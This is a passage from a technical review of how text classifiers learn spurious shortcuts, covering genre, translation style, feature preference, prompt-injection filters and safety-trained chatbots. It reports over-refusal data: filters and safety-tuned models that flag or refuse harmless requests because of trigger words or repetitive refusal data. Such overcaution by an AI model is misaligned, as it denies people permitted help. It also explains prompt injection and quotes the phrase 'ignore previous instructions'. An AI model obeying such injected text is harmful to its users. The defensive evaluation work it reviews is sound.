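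The last two rows make the fairer comparison, because both train GPT-2 to predict every token and differ only in the position of the label. With the label at the end, the model reads the comment once and predicts the label as the next word, instead of comparing the probability of the whole comment under each label. Putting the label at the end nearly doubled the medium-size model's worst-group accuracy. The same network can therefore be more or less vulnerable depending on how it produces the label, but even the classifier with the best score in the table is wrong on 46% of the comments in its worst group.

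## Genre classifiers trained on a single topic

A text's genre is the kind of text it is, such as a news report, a review or a set of instructions, and its topic is what it is about. Most topics can occur in most genres. For example, people report on football, review books about it and explain its rules. In a collected corpus, though, genre and topic often go together. If all the reviews are about albums and all the news reports are about elections, a classifier can tell them apart by words like "guitar" and "vote". A topic supplies hundreds of these coincidental words, and almost every text contains some of them, whereas an actor's name is a single word that few reviews contain.

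Genre classifiers learn topic words as a shortcut when each genre in the training corpus has its own topic. A corpus on one topic doesn't necessarily cause this. If every genre is about football, "goal" may be about equally common in reviews and news reports, so a classifier gains little from it.

### Testing on a topic missing from the training texts

Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, built a corpus of 1.7 million English texts by taking each of six genres from a different source. Every source favours certain topics:

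| Genre | Source | Texts | Favoured topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion | partisan news articles | 126,755 | politics, everyday problems |
| Instructions | StackExchange | 127,472 | nature, engineering |
| News | newswire reports | 16,389 | markets, politics |
| Personal | blogs | 16,432 | everyday life |
| Information | Wikipedia | 97,575 | entertainment, sport, history |
| Reviews | Amazon | 1,302,495 | entertainment, religion, arts |

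The researchers trained a topic model on 2.3 million British web pages and used it to score every text in the corpus on 25 topics. For each topic, they then built two training sets of the same size. For sport, one set had the texts in each genre that scored highest on sport, and the other had those that scored lowest. They trained a classifier on each set and tested both on the same 300 further texts per genre about sport. They cut every text to a random passage of 1,000 characters and removed digits and punctuation, so that formatting would reveal less about the genre.

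The table shows F1 averaged over the 25 topics. Guessing at random among six equally common genres would score about 17. The last column shows the results of a remedy described below.

| Model | Training texts per genre | Trained on the test topic | Trained on other topics | Other topics plus generated texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa | 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 65.1 |
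| RoBERTa | 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| BERT | 30 | 79.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| BERT | 100 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| BERT | 1,000 | 85.1 | 68.8 | 71.9 |

Genre classifiers scored 16 to 30 points lower when their training data left out the test topic. RoBERTa performed about as well with a thousand training texts per genre on other topics as with thirty per genre on the test topic.

The large drop in accuracy probably has two causes. In the training sets about sport, all six genres share a topic, so topic words do little to distinguish them. In the other sets, the texts of each genre can be about whatever topics are common in its source, so topic words help in training but not in the test. The unfamiliar vocabulary of sport would also lower accuracy somewhat, even without a shortcut, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. Nor does it include a test where classifiers are trained on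 a single topic and tested on another, although the paper's summary describes the problem that way.

Another coincidence affects every score in the table. Each genre comes from a single source in both the training and test texts, so a classifier that distinguishes Amazon customers from Wikipedia editors will appear to distinguish reviews from encyclopedia articles. Removing punctuation makes it harder, but not impossible, to tell the sources apart.

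### Generating texts on the missing topic

Roussinov and Sharoff tried to fill the gap with artificial texts. For each of six genres, they fine-tuned a small version of T5, a Google language model, to turn ten keywords into a text of that genre, using only texts on other topics. They then took keywords from texts on the missing topic, without looking at their genre, and had all six generators write from them. The keywords of one reggae album review produced, among other texts, an encyclopedia-style biography, a forum question, another review and an opinion piece. None of them made much sense, but that may not matter, because the same keywords now occurred in every genre and so no longer identified one.

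Adding an equal number of generated texts to the real ones raised F1 by 3 to 6 points, which closes between a tenth and a quarter of the gap. Several controls suggest that the gain came from spreading topic words across genres. With 1,000 texts per genre, RoBERTa scored 78.8 without generated texts, 79.0 with texts generated without topic control, and 78.6 with texts generated using keywords from the wrong topics. Shuffling the genre labels of the generated texts also removed the gain. The developer doesn't need to know the new topic in advance, because the keywords can come from the unlabelled texts to be classified.

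The effect varied a lot between topics. In RoBERTa's largest training sets, the generated texts lowered the score on eight of the 25 topics, including business, where it fell from 93.8 to 88.5. With 30 texts per genre, F1 on sport rose from 49.0 to 75.5, but F1 on engineering fell from 55.0 to 47.5. Roussinov and Sharoff think the method fails where a topic occurs almost entirely in one genre, as law does in news, because the generators for the other genres then have nothing to train on. Their own figures don't support this very well, since law lost 4 points with 30 texts per genre but gained 5 with 100 and 8 with 1,000. Sport gained the most with 30 texts but lost almost 6 points with 100, so the results for single topics are probably too noisy to explain.

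### Language models that learn from examples in the prompt

Roussinov and Sharoff also tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning it. They put five texts from each of two genres into the prompt, asked for criteria that distinguish the genres, and had it apply those criteria to a new text. Over 72 trials, it was right 83% of the time when the examples were on the same topic as the new text and 42% of the time when they were not. With 72 trials, 42% is consistent with guessing, which would average 50%. People were right 88% of the time. Some of ChatGPT's criteria were plainly about topic, such as whether the texts were about musicians.

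*Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina, 2024) reports the same weakness in later models. The researchers reused the corpus and topics, with 250 test texts per condition. They also tried a detailed instruction that listed genre features to use, such as tone, purpose and sentence structure, and ruled out topic.

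| Model | Examples on the test topic (%) | Examples on other topics (%) | Other topics, detailed instruction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 63.2 |

GPT-4o was the most accurate model when given examples on the right topic, and it lost the most accuracy without them. Asking it to classify by genre, without explaining what genre is, raised its accuracy only from 68.8% to 70.0%.

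It isn't clear that the detailed instruction works by removing the topic shortcut. The researchers never combined it with examples on the test topic, so it might have raised those scores too. When they used the same approach to detect AI-written text, GPT-4o reached 85.2% with examples on other topics, higher than its 82.8% with a basic prompt and examples on the test topic. Clearer instructions seem to help in general. All of these models are at least two years old, and the gaps may differ in size for current ones.

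### Controlling how much content the classes share

The genre corpus has a fixed association between topic and label. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied a task where they could vary this kind of association. They trained RoBERTa to identify which English translation of the Bible a five-verse passage came from. Every translation has the same content, so the task is about style. The researchers could vary the association between content and label by choosing how many passages the training sets for the different translations had in common.

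Their measure of this is the overlap

α = 1 − I(C; S)/H(S),

where C is the passage, S is the translation, H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation before seeing anything, and I(C; S) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once one knows which passage it is. With two translations, H(S) is one bit. A passage that occurs in only one of the training sets gives the translation away and leaves no uncertainty, while a passage that occurs in both leaves the full bit. If 40% of each set is shared, an average of 0.4 bits remains and α is 0.4. At α = 0 the content identifies the translation perfectly, and at α = 1 it is no help at all.

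They trained a classifier at each of six levels of overlap and tested it at all six. The test passages were always new.

| α in training | Accuracy with the same α in the test (%) | Accuracy with α = 1 in the test (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 94.9 | 55.3 |
| 0.2 | 94.7 | 65.4 |
| 0.4 | 91.5 | 75.5 |
| 0.6 | 89.5 | 81.8 |
| 0.8 | 87.8 | 86.7 |
| 1.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

The in-distribution score falls as the overlap grows, because the classifier loses a useful cue, but the score on tests where content is useless rises by 31 points. Choosing among the six classifiers by in-distribution score would therefore select the one that does worst on those tests. The classifier trained at α = 1 scored between 85.9% and 88.6% at every level, so the difference in style was learnable.

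Content probably helps, even though no test passage occurs in training, because Liu and colleagues assigned the unshared passages to the translations in sequence. If that sequence follows the order of the Bible, then at α = 0 one translation supplies the first half and the other the second half, so "Jesus" occurs with only one of the labels. A classifier could then easily label a new passage from the Gospels without using style.

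One way to check this guess is to compare the scores with those of a rule that classifies passages only by which half of the Bible they come from. At α = 0.2, all of the first translation's unshared passages come from the first half, and three quarters of the second translation's come from the second half. The rule gets half of the shared passages right, so its overall accuracy is 80%. From α = 0.6 upwards, both translations' unshared passages come from the first half, so the rule is no better than chance.

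| α in the test | Classifier trained at α = 0 (%) | Rule that only knows the half (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 94.9 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 82.2 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 63.8 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 55.1 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 55.3 | 50 |

The match is close enough that the classifier had probably learned a topic shortcut and very little about style.

The pattern was similar with five translations. Classifiers trained at α = 0 scored 96.0% on the matching test and 52.1% at α = 1, while those trained at α = 1 scored 79.2%. The researchers also trained probes that used a classifier's internal activations to find the same passage in another translation. The probes succeeded more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained at α = 0 and less than 10% of the time for those trained at α = 1, so the classifiers had largely discarded content once it stopped predicting the label.

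In the experiment with two translations, the training set at α = 1 contains half as many different passages as the one at α = 0, because each passage occurs twice. The α = 1 set would be less varied by most measures of vocabulary diversity, but it produced the better classifier because the same content appeared under both labels. The evidence covers only one model and one rather unusual book.

### When two features coincide perfectly

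At α = 0, "which translation" and "which part of the Bible" fit the training labels equally well, so the data don't indicate which one the developer meant. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many rules, and that a learner's preferences among them are its inductive bias. If the concept and the coincidence always predict the same label in training, this bias determines which one the classifier learns.

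Researchers measured such preferences on a large scale in 2026. In their main example, a language model learned to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. It could classify every training text correctly using either the language or the presence of code. When the researchers tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

They repeated this with 37 features, including formality, passive voice, capital letters, lying and harmful advice. This gave 663 usable pairs of features, and they trained classifiers on both possible combinations of each pair. Other language models wrote the passages, using the same list of subjects for both classes, so topic did not help to tell the classes apart. The classifier was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, either fine-tuned or with a probe trained on its activations.

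For features A and B, let d(A, B) be the log-odds that the classifier gives to A's label over B's, averaged over the two kinds of text in which A and B disagree. The researchers found that they could assign each feature a single number s, its strength, such that

d(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

Chess ratings work similarly. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result. If language had a strength of 9 and code 4 (invented figures), d would be 5, and the classifier would favour the language's label by odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1.

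To test the formula, they estimated the strengths from all pairs except one and predicted the result for the remaining pair. For fine-tuning, the predictions were right about which feature the classifier followed in 92.4% of pairs, and they explained 74% of the variation in d. For probes, the figures were 96.5% and 85%. The preferences were also consistent: if a classifier followed feature A over B and B over C, it followed A over C at least 98% of the time.

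For probes, a short calculation shows where the strengths come from. Let a be the average difference in activations between Spanish and English texts, and b the difference between code and prose. Measured from the midpoint, Spanish code lies at (a + b)/2 and English prose at −(a + b)/2, so a simple probe scores texts along the direction a + b. Spanish prose lies at (a − b)/2, and its score is

(a − b)/2 · (a + b) = (|a|² − |b|²)/2.

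The cross terms cancel, so the sign depends only on which difference is larger. A feature that changes the activations a lot, such as the language of the whole passage, outweighs one that changes them a little. In fine-tuned models, the size of the difference predicted strength less well, and the two methods ranked the features somewhat differently.

Lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user were among the weakest features. A classifier meant to detect lies would therefore tend to learn a tone or format instead if the lies in its training data happened to share one.

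A single number per feature leaves some things out. The fine-tuned model learned mood when the researchers trained it on confident, happy texts against hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when they paired confidence with sadness instead. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label. An AI system ran most of the experiments, and the person who wrote them up thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, though probably not the main one.

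### Where the preference comes from

The amount of pre-training can change which cues a model relies on. Warstadt and colleagues trained twelve versions of RoBERTa from scratch on between a million and a billion words, and compared them with the public version, trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on sentences where a grammatical property and a superficial one coincided. In one task, the main verb of every positive sentence ended in "-ing", and every positive sentence also contained "the". Models with little pre-training could learn the grammatical property when it was the only cue, but they relied on the superficial one when both were available. Only the public version relied on the grammatical property with some regularity. The researchers also replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the training sentences with ones where the two properties did not coincide. Models with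 more pre-training generally needed fewer of these to switch to the grammatical property.

A model's prior preference can also favour the concept. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, showed GPT-3 sixteen examples in which positive film reviews had one label and negative restaurant reviews had the other. When it was then given positive restaurant reviews, GPT-3 labelled them by sentiment. This is right if the user wants to sort reviews by sentiment, but wrong if they want to separate films from restaurants. On pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to use superficial cues such as word overlap, while a version trained to follow instructions used the meaning. Telling the instruction-trained version to use the alternative feature raised the share of answers that followed it from 30.5% to 54.7% on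 average, so an instruction often wasn't enough.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of how the preference interacts with the amount of data. They treat a learner as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. The total cost of a rule is

L + N · D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training texts, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule wastes by predicting imperfectly. L depends on what the learner already knows, which would explain why pre-training matters.

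Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.1 bits per text, while the concept takes 1,000 bits and adds none. The shortcut gives the shorter total description up to 9,000 texts, and the concept does after that. Marty and colleagues found such switches in networks trained on pictures of coloured digits, but they did not test text. The theory also predicts that with still more data, a learner may switch to complicated cues that work only for the sources it was trained on.

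When the coincidence is perfect, D is zero for both rules, so N drops out of the comparison and the classifier learns the rule that is easier to describe, however many texts the developer collects. More Spanish code and English prose would not change the result, but some English code might. In the 2026 experiments, adding a third combination of features, labelled according to the weaker feature, let the classifier handle the fourth correctly in 69% of pairs. It usually failed when the other feature was much stronger.

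## Prompt-injection filters that react to single words

Adding a missing combination of features to the training data is also the main remedy for false alarms in prompt-injection filters. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in that material, such as an email the model is supposed to summarise, hoping the model will follow them. Many developers therefore put a filter in front of the model, usually a small classifier that labels each incoming text as harmless or an attack. A false alarm blocks an ordinary request or document.

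A typical attack contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions". If "ignore" is common in the attacks a developer collects and rare in the harmless texts, the filter can learn to flag the word itself. For example, the open-source filter ProtectAIv2 labelled the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an attack. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) notes that developers nevertheless report near-perfect accuracy on their own evaluation sets.

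### The NotInject test set

Li, Liu and colleagues built a test set called NotInject to measure these false alarms and described it in *PIGuard* (2025). The detailed figures below come from the first version of that paper, *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024).

To find suitable words, the researchers ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts, then picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. The language model GPT-4o-mini and then three people with security expertise removed words with no particular connection to attacks, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless texts around these words, and the researchers checked the texts. NotInject has 339 texts in three levels of difficulty, with 113 texts each for one, two and three trigger words.

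| Filter | One trigger word (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) | Other harmless texts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptGuard | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.8 |
| Deepset | 5.3 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 34.1 |
| Fmops | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 34.6 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 76.1 | 47.8 | 46.0 | 86.2 |
| LakeraGuard (commercial) | 90.3 | 92.9 | 79.6 | 90.9 |

The table shows the share of harmless texts that each filter let through. ProtectAIv2 scored 56.6% overall, and the other three open-source filters scored between 1% and 6%. Li and Liu summarise the open-source results as below 60% and close to the 50% expected from guessing, but only ProtectAIv2 is near 50%. The 50% is also not a very useful comparison, because every text in NotInject is harmless, so a filter that never flags anything scores 100%. Llama Guard 3, a larger model that screens for harmful content in general, scored 99.7% but recognised only 28% of the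 attacks in a separate test.

The three weakest filters also flag most ordinary harmless texts, so trigger words can't be the main reason for their low scores. All four open-source filters are 26 to 30 points less accurate on NotInject than on the other harmless texts. This gap is a better estimate of the trigger words' effect, but a rough one, because the two kinds of text also differ in other ways.

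The difficulty levels also differ in topic. Everyday questions make up 58 of the texts with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions increase from 16 to 41. The technical subject matter may therefore partly explain ProtectAIv2's fall from 76% to 46%.

Newer guard models do much better on this test. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flagged fewer than 4% of the texts with three trigger words. The rate for a third model, Granite, rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. Like Llama Guard 3, these models screen for unsafe content in general, so a low false-alarm rate may partly mean that they seldom flag injections at all.

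### PIGuard's remedy

The researchers first trained a filter of their own. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 on about 76,000 texts, mostly from 20 public datasets, of which roughly four fifths were harmless. They then corrected it in three steps:

1. They fed every token in the vocabulary to the filter on its own. They assumed that a lone token can't be an attack, so any token that the filter flagged was a sign of bias.
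2. They had GPT-4o-mini write harmless texts containing random combinations of one, two or three flagged tokens, and used a language model to check that the texts really were harmless.
3. They added these texts to the training data and trained a new filter from scratch.

The procedure doesn't need a human expert to list suspicious words. It generated 1,000 texts. The final training data include 762 of them, presumably those that passed the check, which make up about 1% of the total. The next table shows accuracy at each stage and the results of generating fewer or more texts.

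| Training data | NotInject (%) | Other harmless texts (%) | Attacks recognised (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public datasets | 75.2 | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| With 435 extra attacks in rare formats | 64.3 | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Also with 500 generated harmless texts | 74.6 | 82.2 | 80.6 |
| Also with 1,000 (the released filter) | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| Also with 2,000 | 92.6 | 86.0 | 71.1 |

The second row shows how a token coincidence can arise by accident. The public datasets contained few attacks in formats such as emails, spreadsheets and log files, so the researchers generated 435 more, but no harmless texts in the same formats. The filter then recognised more attacks, but its accuracy on NotInject fell by 11 points, even though the new texts made up only 0.6% of the training data. Similarly, in the film-review experiments, an actor's name in 1% of the reviews was enough to control the classifier.

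With 1,000 generated texts, accuracy on NotInject rose by 23 points, and the filter detected slightly more attacks than before the correction. The headline gain instead compares the average of the three accuracies for ProtectAIv2 (63.8%) and PIGuard (83.5%). The difference is about 20 points, or 30.8% in relative terms (Li, Liu and colleagues give 30.4% in the published version).

The last row shows that the share of attacks the filter recognised was five points lower with 2,000 generated texts than with none. The researchers settled on 1,000 because it gave the highest average on these same tests, though its lead over 2,000 was only 0.2 points. Training from scratch was also necessary, since fine-tuning the existing filter on the generated texts raised its accuracy on NotInject only from 64.3% to 68.1%.

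### Results on other harmless texts

NotInject is a rather favourable test of this remedy. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test texts and the added training texts from the same prompt, and each text in both sets uses one, two or three suspicious words. The two sets of words came from different procedures, but a filter could still learn that short texts in GPT-4o-mini's style are harmless whatever words they contain. By this report's definitions, the 87.3% is closer to an in-distribution score than to an out-of-distribution one.

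The gains are smaller on texts from other sources. Accuracy rose by 4 points on the other harmless texts, and from 87.9% to 91.2% on deliberately difficult harmless texts from the filter benchmark PINT. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter flagged 2.4% of harmless texts from ordinary language tasks such as summarisation and spam detection, compared with 92.6% for PromptGuard. But those texts were not chosen for their trigger words, and an earlier ProtectAI filter flagged only 0.6% of them.

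Security-related texts may be the hardest case, since people who write about attacks use words that appear in attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests filters on such harmless prompts from public collections. It reports that false alarms on these prompts differ from those on purpose-written texts like NotInject, and that none of the earlier work it reviews had eliminated them. Li and Liu warn that NotInject may underestimate the problem in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

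A moderate false-alarm rate can still make a filter impractical. PIGuard detects 77% of attacks and flags 14% of the other harmless texts. If one incoming text in a thousand were an attack, then out of 100,000 texts the filter would flag 77 of the 100 attacks and about 14,200 harmless texts. Only about one flagged text in 185 would be an attack.

### Trigger words in models trained to resist injections

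Another defence is to fine-tune the language model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in the material it processes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on the open models Llama 3 and Mistral. They also tested five separate filters. They report that a single trigger token raised false refusals by up to 50%, and that accuracy on topics outside the defence data fell by up to 40%. Their detailed results support a weaker version of both claims.

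The 50% comes from LakeraGuard, a filter, rather than from a fine-tuned model. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of a set of ordinary harmless texts and 58.5% of a different set, the 113 NotInject texts with three trigger words each. Li and Liu had measured a false-alarm rate of only 20% for LakeraGuard on the same NotInject texts, so the product or its settings had probably changed since then.

A better test is to delete the trigger words from the NotInject texts and run the filters again:

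| Filter | Flagged with trigger words (%) | Flagged without them (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| Fmops | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The trigger words account for 30 points of ProtectAIv2's false alarms but only 11 of LakeraGuard's, so most of the 49-point difference for LakeraGuard must have another cause. These figures may understate the effect, because deleting words can break a sentence, and a filter may then flag it for being broken.

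The fine-tuned models reacted much less to the trigger words. On the same 113 texts, Llama 3 had a false-alarm rate of 7.1% without a defence, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. Mistral's rates were 2.7%, 15.0% and 0%. The researchers asked each model whether the text was an injection instead of giving it the request to carry out, so these rates may not reflect how often the models would refuse in normal use.

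Li, Yu and colleagues tested the claim about topics with three sets of exam-style questions on science, general knowledge and mathematics. The largest drop in average accuracy was from 31.6% to 12.8%, for Llama 3 with StruQ. That is 18.8 percentage points, or 59% of the original accuracy, and neither figure matches the reported 40%. The researchers did not test the models on topics that the defence data covered, so a drop on these questions could reflect general damage from fine-tuning.

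The order of the questions seems to explain most of the drop. The researchers say this test used one question per prompt, but three of their four averages for the defended models match those from another of their experiments, which put two unrelated questions in each prompt. In that experiment, average accuracy on the first question fell by only 3 to 7 points after fine-tuning, but the models often didn't answer the second. Llama 3 with StruQ failed to answer 6% of the general-knowledge questions that came first and 90% of those that came second.

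For Llama 3 this is partly by design, since the researchers put the second question in a separate input field, and StruQ and SecAlign train a model to treat such fields as data. For Mistral both questions were in the same field, yet the share without an answer still rose from 2% to 62% with StruQ and from 1% to 90% with SecAlign. Injected instructions usually come after the user's own, so a later position in the prompt correlates with the attack label, much as a trigger word does.

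### Repetition in safety training data

Chatbots also refuse harmless requests because of more general safety training, in which developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, argue that repetitive wording in the refusals is a cause. They measured the vocabulary diversity of about 100,000 responses from each of three safety datasets and from a control set of general instruction data:

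| Responses | Entropy | Distinct token pairs (%) | TTR in 50-token segments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 4.8 | 0.67 |
| Tülu 3, safety part | 10.05 | 10.3 | 0.66 |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 15.2 | 0.64 |
| Tülu 3, general part (control) | 12.05 | 20.5 | 0.75 |

Entropy measures how unpredictable a token is from the overall token frequencies alone. If the unit is bits, an entropy of 9.18 corresponds to a choice among about 580 equally common tokens, and 12.05 to a choice among about 4,200. The second column gives the number of different pairs of adjacent tokens divided by the total number of such pairs.

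Safety responses are clearly more repetitive than the control set on every measure, though by less than the researchers' summary suggests. The summary reports an average entropy of 9.2 and an average pair diversity of 4.8% across the three datasets, but those are the values for WildJailbreak, the most repetitive of the three by these measures. The correct averages are 10.1 for entropy and 10.1% for pair diversity. Judging by its most frequent phrases, the control set also contains a good deal of Spanish, and mixing languages raises diversity.

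One experiment tested whether repetition is linked to false refusals by training versions of a small Llama model on data with different shares of safety examples. Each version was tested on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How can I smash my exam next week?" The false refusal rate was 63% with no safety examples, 84% when they made up 40% of the data, and 97% when they made up all of it.

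This experiment does not test the effect of repetition, because a larger share of safety examples also means more refusals and fewer ordinary answers. A model trained only on refusals would probably refuse nearly everything, even if the refusals were worded in many different ways. A proper test would keep the number of refusals constant and vary only their wording. The starting point is also odd, because if the model already refused 63% of the questions with no safety data, most of its false refusals had some other cause.

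Liu, Zhou and colleagues cut false refusals by 35 points without changing the data. They added a term to the training objective that acts on the model's internal activations. They say this term discourages activations from varying mainly along a few directions, but their formula rewards such variation, so it is hard to treat the improvement as evidence for their explanation. They also doubt that collecting more varied refusals would help much, because refusals have to be direct and unambiguous, which leaves few ways to phrase them.

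Something in the requests has to coincide with refusal for a model to learn which ones to refuse, since repetition in the responses can't determine that by itself. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) looks for such cues in the wording left over when the openly harmful words are deleted from a harmful request. If many harmful requests in the training data ask for "a step-by-step guide", for example, that phrase could become a trigger. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to these leftover phrases than the harmless requests they answered.

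*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the wording of refusals matters too. It separates the refusal statement in each training response from the explanation that follows, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. Formulaic openings also made models more sensitive to superficial cues, even when the openings contained no explicit refusal. This fits the repetition hypothesis, although removing a stock phrase is not the same as varying it.

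### Limits of balancing words across classes

PIGuard's generated texts partly balance the data by making suspicious words less one-sided. Schwartz and Stanovsky object that balancing single words leaves coincidences in combinations of words, such as "very good" and "not bad". The first step of PIGuard's procedure has the same limitation because it checks one token at a time. A filter might pass "previous" and "instructions" separately but flag every text that contains both. Such combinations could explain why PIGuard's accuracy falls from 91.2% with one trigger word to 81.4% with three, but so could the change in topics between the levels.

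Their other objection is that balancing can remove useful evidence. When the context doesn't settle the matter, people rely on what a word usually implies, such as when they assume that somebody who received a gift is happy. A model that has seen gifts equally often with happy and unhappy people can't make that assumption. Likewise, "ignore" is weak but real evidence of an injection, and a filter trained on fully balanced data couldn't use the word by itself.

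The naive Bayes weights from the first section show how far PIGuard is from full balance. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, and a trigger word occurs in 1,000 attacks and 10 harmless texts. Its weight towards "attack" is ln(1001/11), or 4.51. Adding 30 harmless texts with the word lowers the weight to 3.20, so the word still counts as evidence, but other words can outweigh it more easily. Bringing the weight to zero would take 990 added texts in total.

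PIGuard's results are consistent with this objection. A moderate number of generated texts reduced false alarms without reducing attack detection, but doubling the number did reduce it. The researchers also applied a general method for reducing reliance on spurious words, from the 2021 paper with the Spielberg example. It raised accuracy on NotInject to 86.7%, almost as high as PIGuard's, but the share of attacks recognised fell from 76.0% to 65.5%. Apparently, reducing the influence of suspicious words removed useful evidence, while training the filter on harmless uses of them did not.

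Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some coincidences and improve generalisation, but they instead recommend training data with richer contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, so that a model learns when a word's usual meaning doesn't apply. PIGuard's harmless texts similarly provide contexts in which words like "ignore" don't signal an attack. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) report in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that a text-only filter also benefited from harmless training examples that resemble attacks.

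They also suggest letting a classifier abstain when it is uncertain. Their example, "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", could be praise or criticism. A RoBERTa model trained on film reviews classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise". A prompt-injection filter could pass uncertain cases to a slower check instead of blocking them, but this works only if the filter's confidence drops when a trigger word is the only evidence. ProtectAIv2 and PromptGuard wrongly flagged the NotInject text that Li and Liu examined in detail, both with high confidence.

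## An experiment that varies the size of the vocabulary

Real collections of text differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of vocabulary size. An invented language avoids this problem. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks on short strings of arbitrary tokens and varied the number of distinct tokens from 50 to 10,000.

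The networks in this experiment are trained to predict the next token, the ordinary training task of a language model, and not to classify text. The experiment is still relevant because the networks can solve the task in two ways, by learning something about individual tokens or by learning a rule that applies to any token.

### Completing a pattern

Each prompt has five tokens. The first three are an example of a pattern, the last two begin a new instance of it, and the network has to supply the missing token. With ordinary words in place of the arbitrary tokens, two prompts might look like this:

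| Prompt | Pattern | Correct next token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cup fox cup hat owl | ABA | hat |
| cup fox fox hat owl | ABB | owl |

The general solution is to check whether the third token repeats the first or the second, and then copy the fourth or the fifth accordingly. In the basic version of the task, every prompt uses randomly drawn tokens, so no single token helps predict the pattern.

The networks had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with about 86 million parameters, and started from random weights. Each was trained on two million different prompts, regardless of vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 50 tokens allows about 11 million possible prompts, and one of 100 tokens allows about 188 million. A network that had only memorised whole prompts would therefore fail on most new ones.

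### The flip rate

A high score on new prompts doesn't reveal how a network arrives at its answers, so Li and Webb intervened in its internal activations. They averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts, which gives a vector e_ABA, and did the same for ABB prompts. Then they took a new ABA prompt and changed the activation z at its third token, in every layer at once, to

z − e_ABA + e_ABB.

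If the network represents the pattern the same way for all tokens, it should now treat "cup fox cup hat owl" as an ABB prompt and answer "owl". The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer switches to the one the other pattern requires.

A flip rate near 100% is good evidence that the network has a general representation of the pattern. A low flip rate is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the network might store the pattern at another position or in a form that averaging doesn't capture.

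| What varied | Less variety | Flip rate (%) | More variety | Flip rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0 | 500 tokens or more | near 100 |
| Number of patterns (100 tokens) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
| Number of training prompts (10,000 tokens) | 200 | near 0 | 100,000 or more | 100 |
| Tokens restricted to one role | all | near 0 | none | 98 |

With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two patterns, networks answered new prompts correctly but had a flip rate of only 5%. At some vocabulary size between 100 and 500 tokens, the networks began to learn the general representation at the same time as the task.

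The networks in the third row overfitted, mostly because they had so little training data. Their 200 prompts contain at most 800 different tokens, so at least 92% of the 10,000-token vocabulary never occurred in training.

Li and Webb also trained a plain network without attention heads, the components that traced the actor's name in film reviews. It reached a flip rate of 100% with 10,000 tokens but needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

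### Tokens that play only one role

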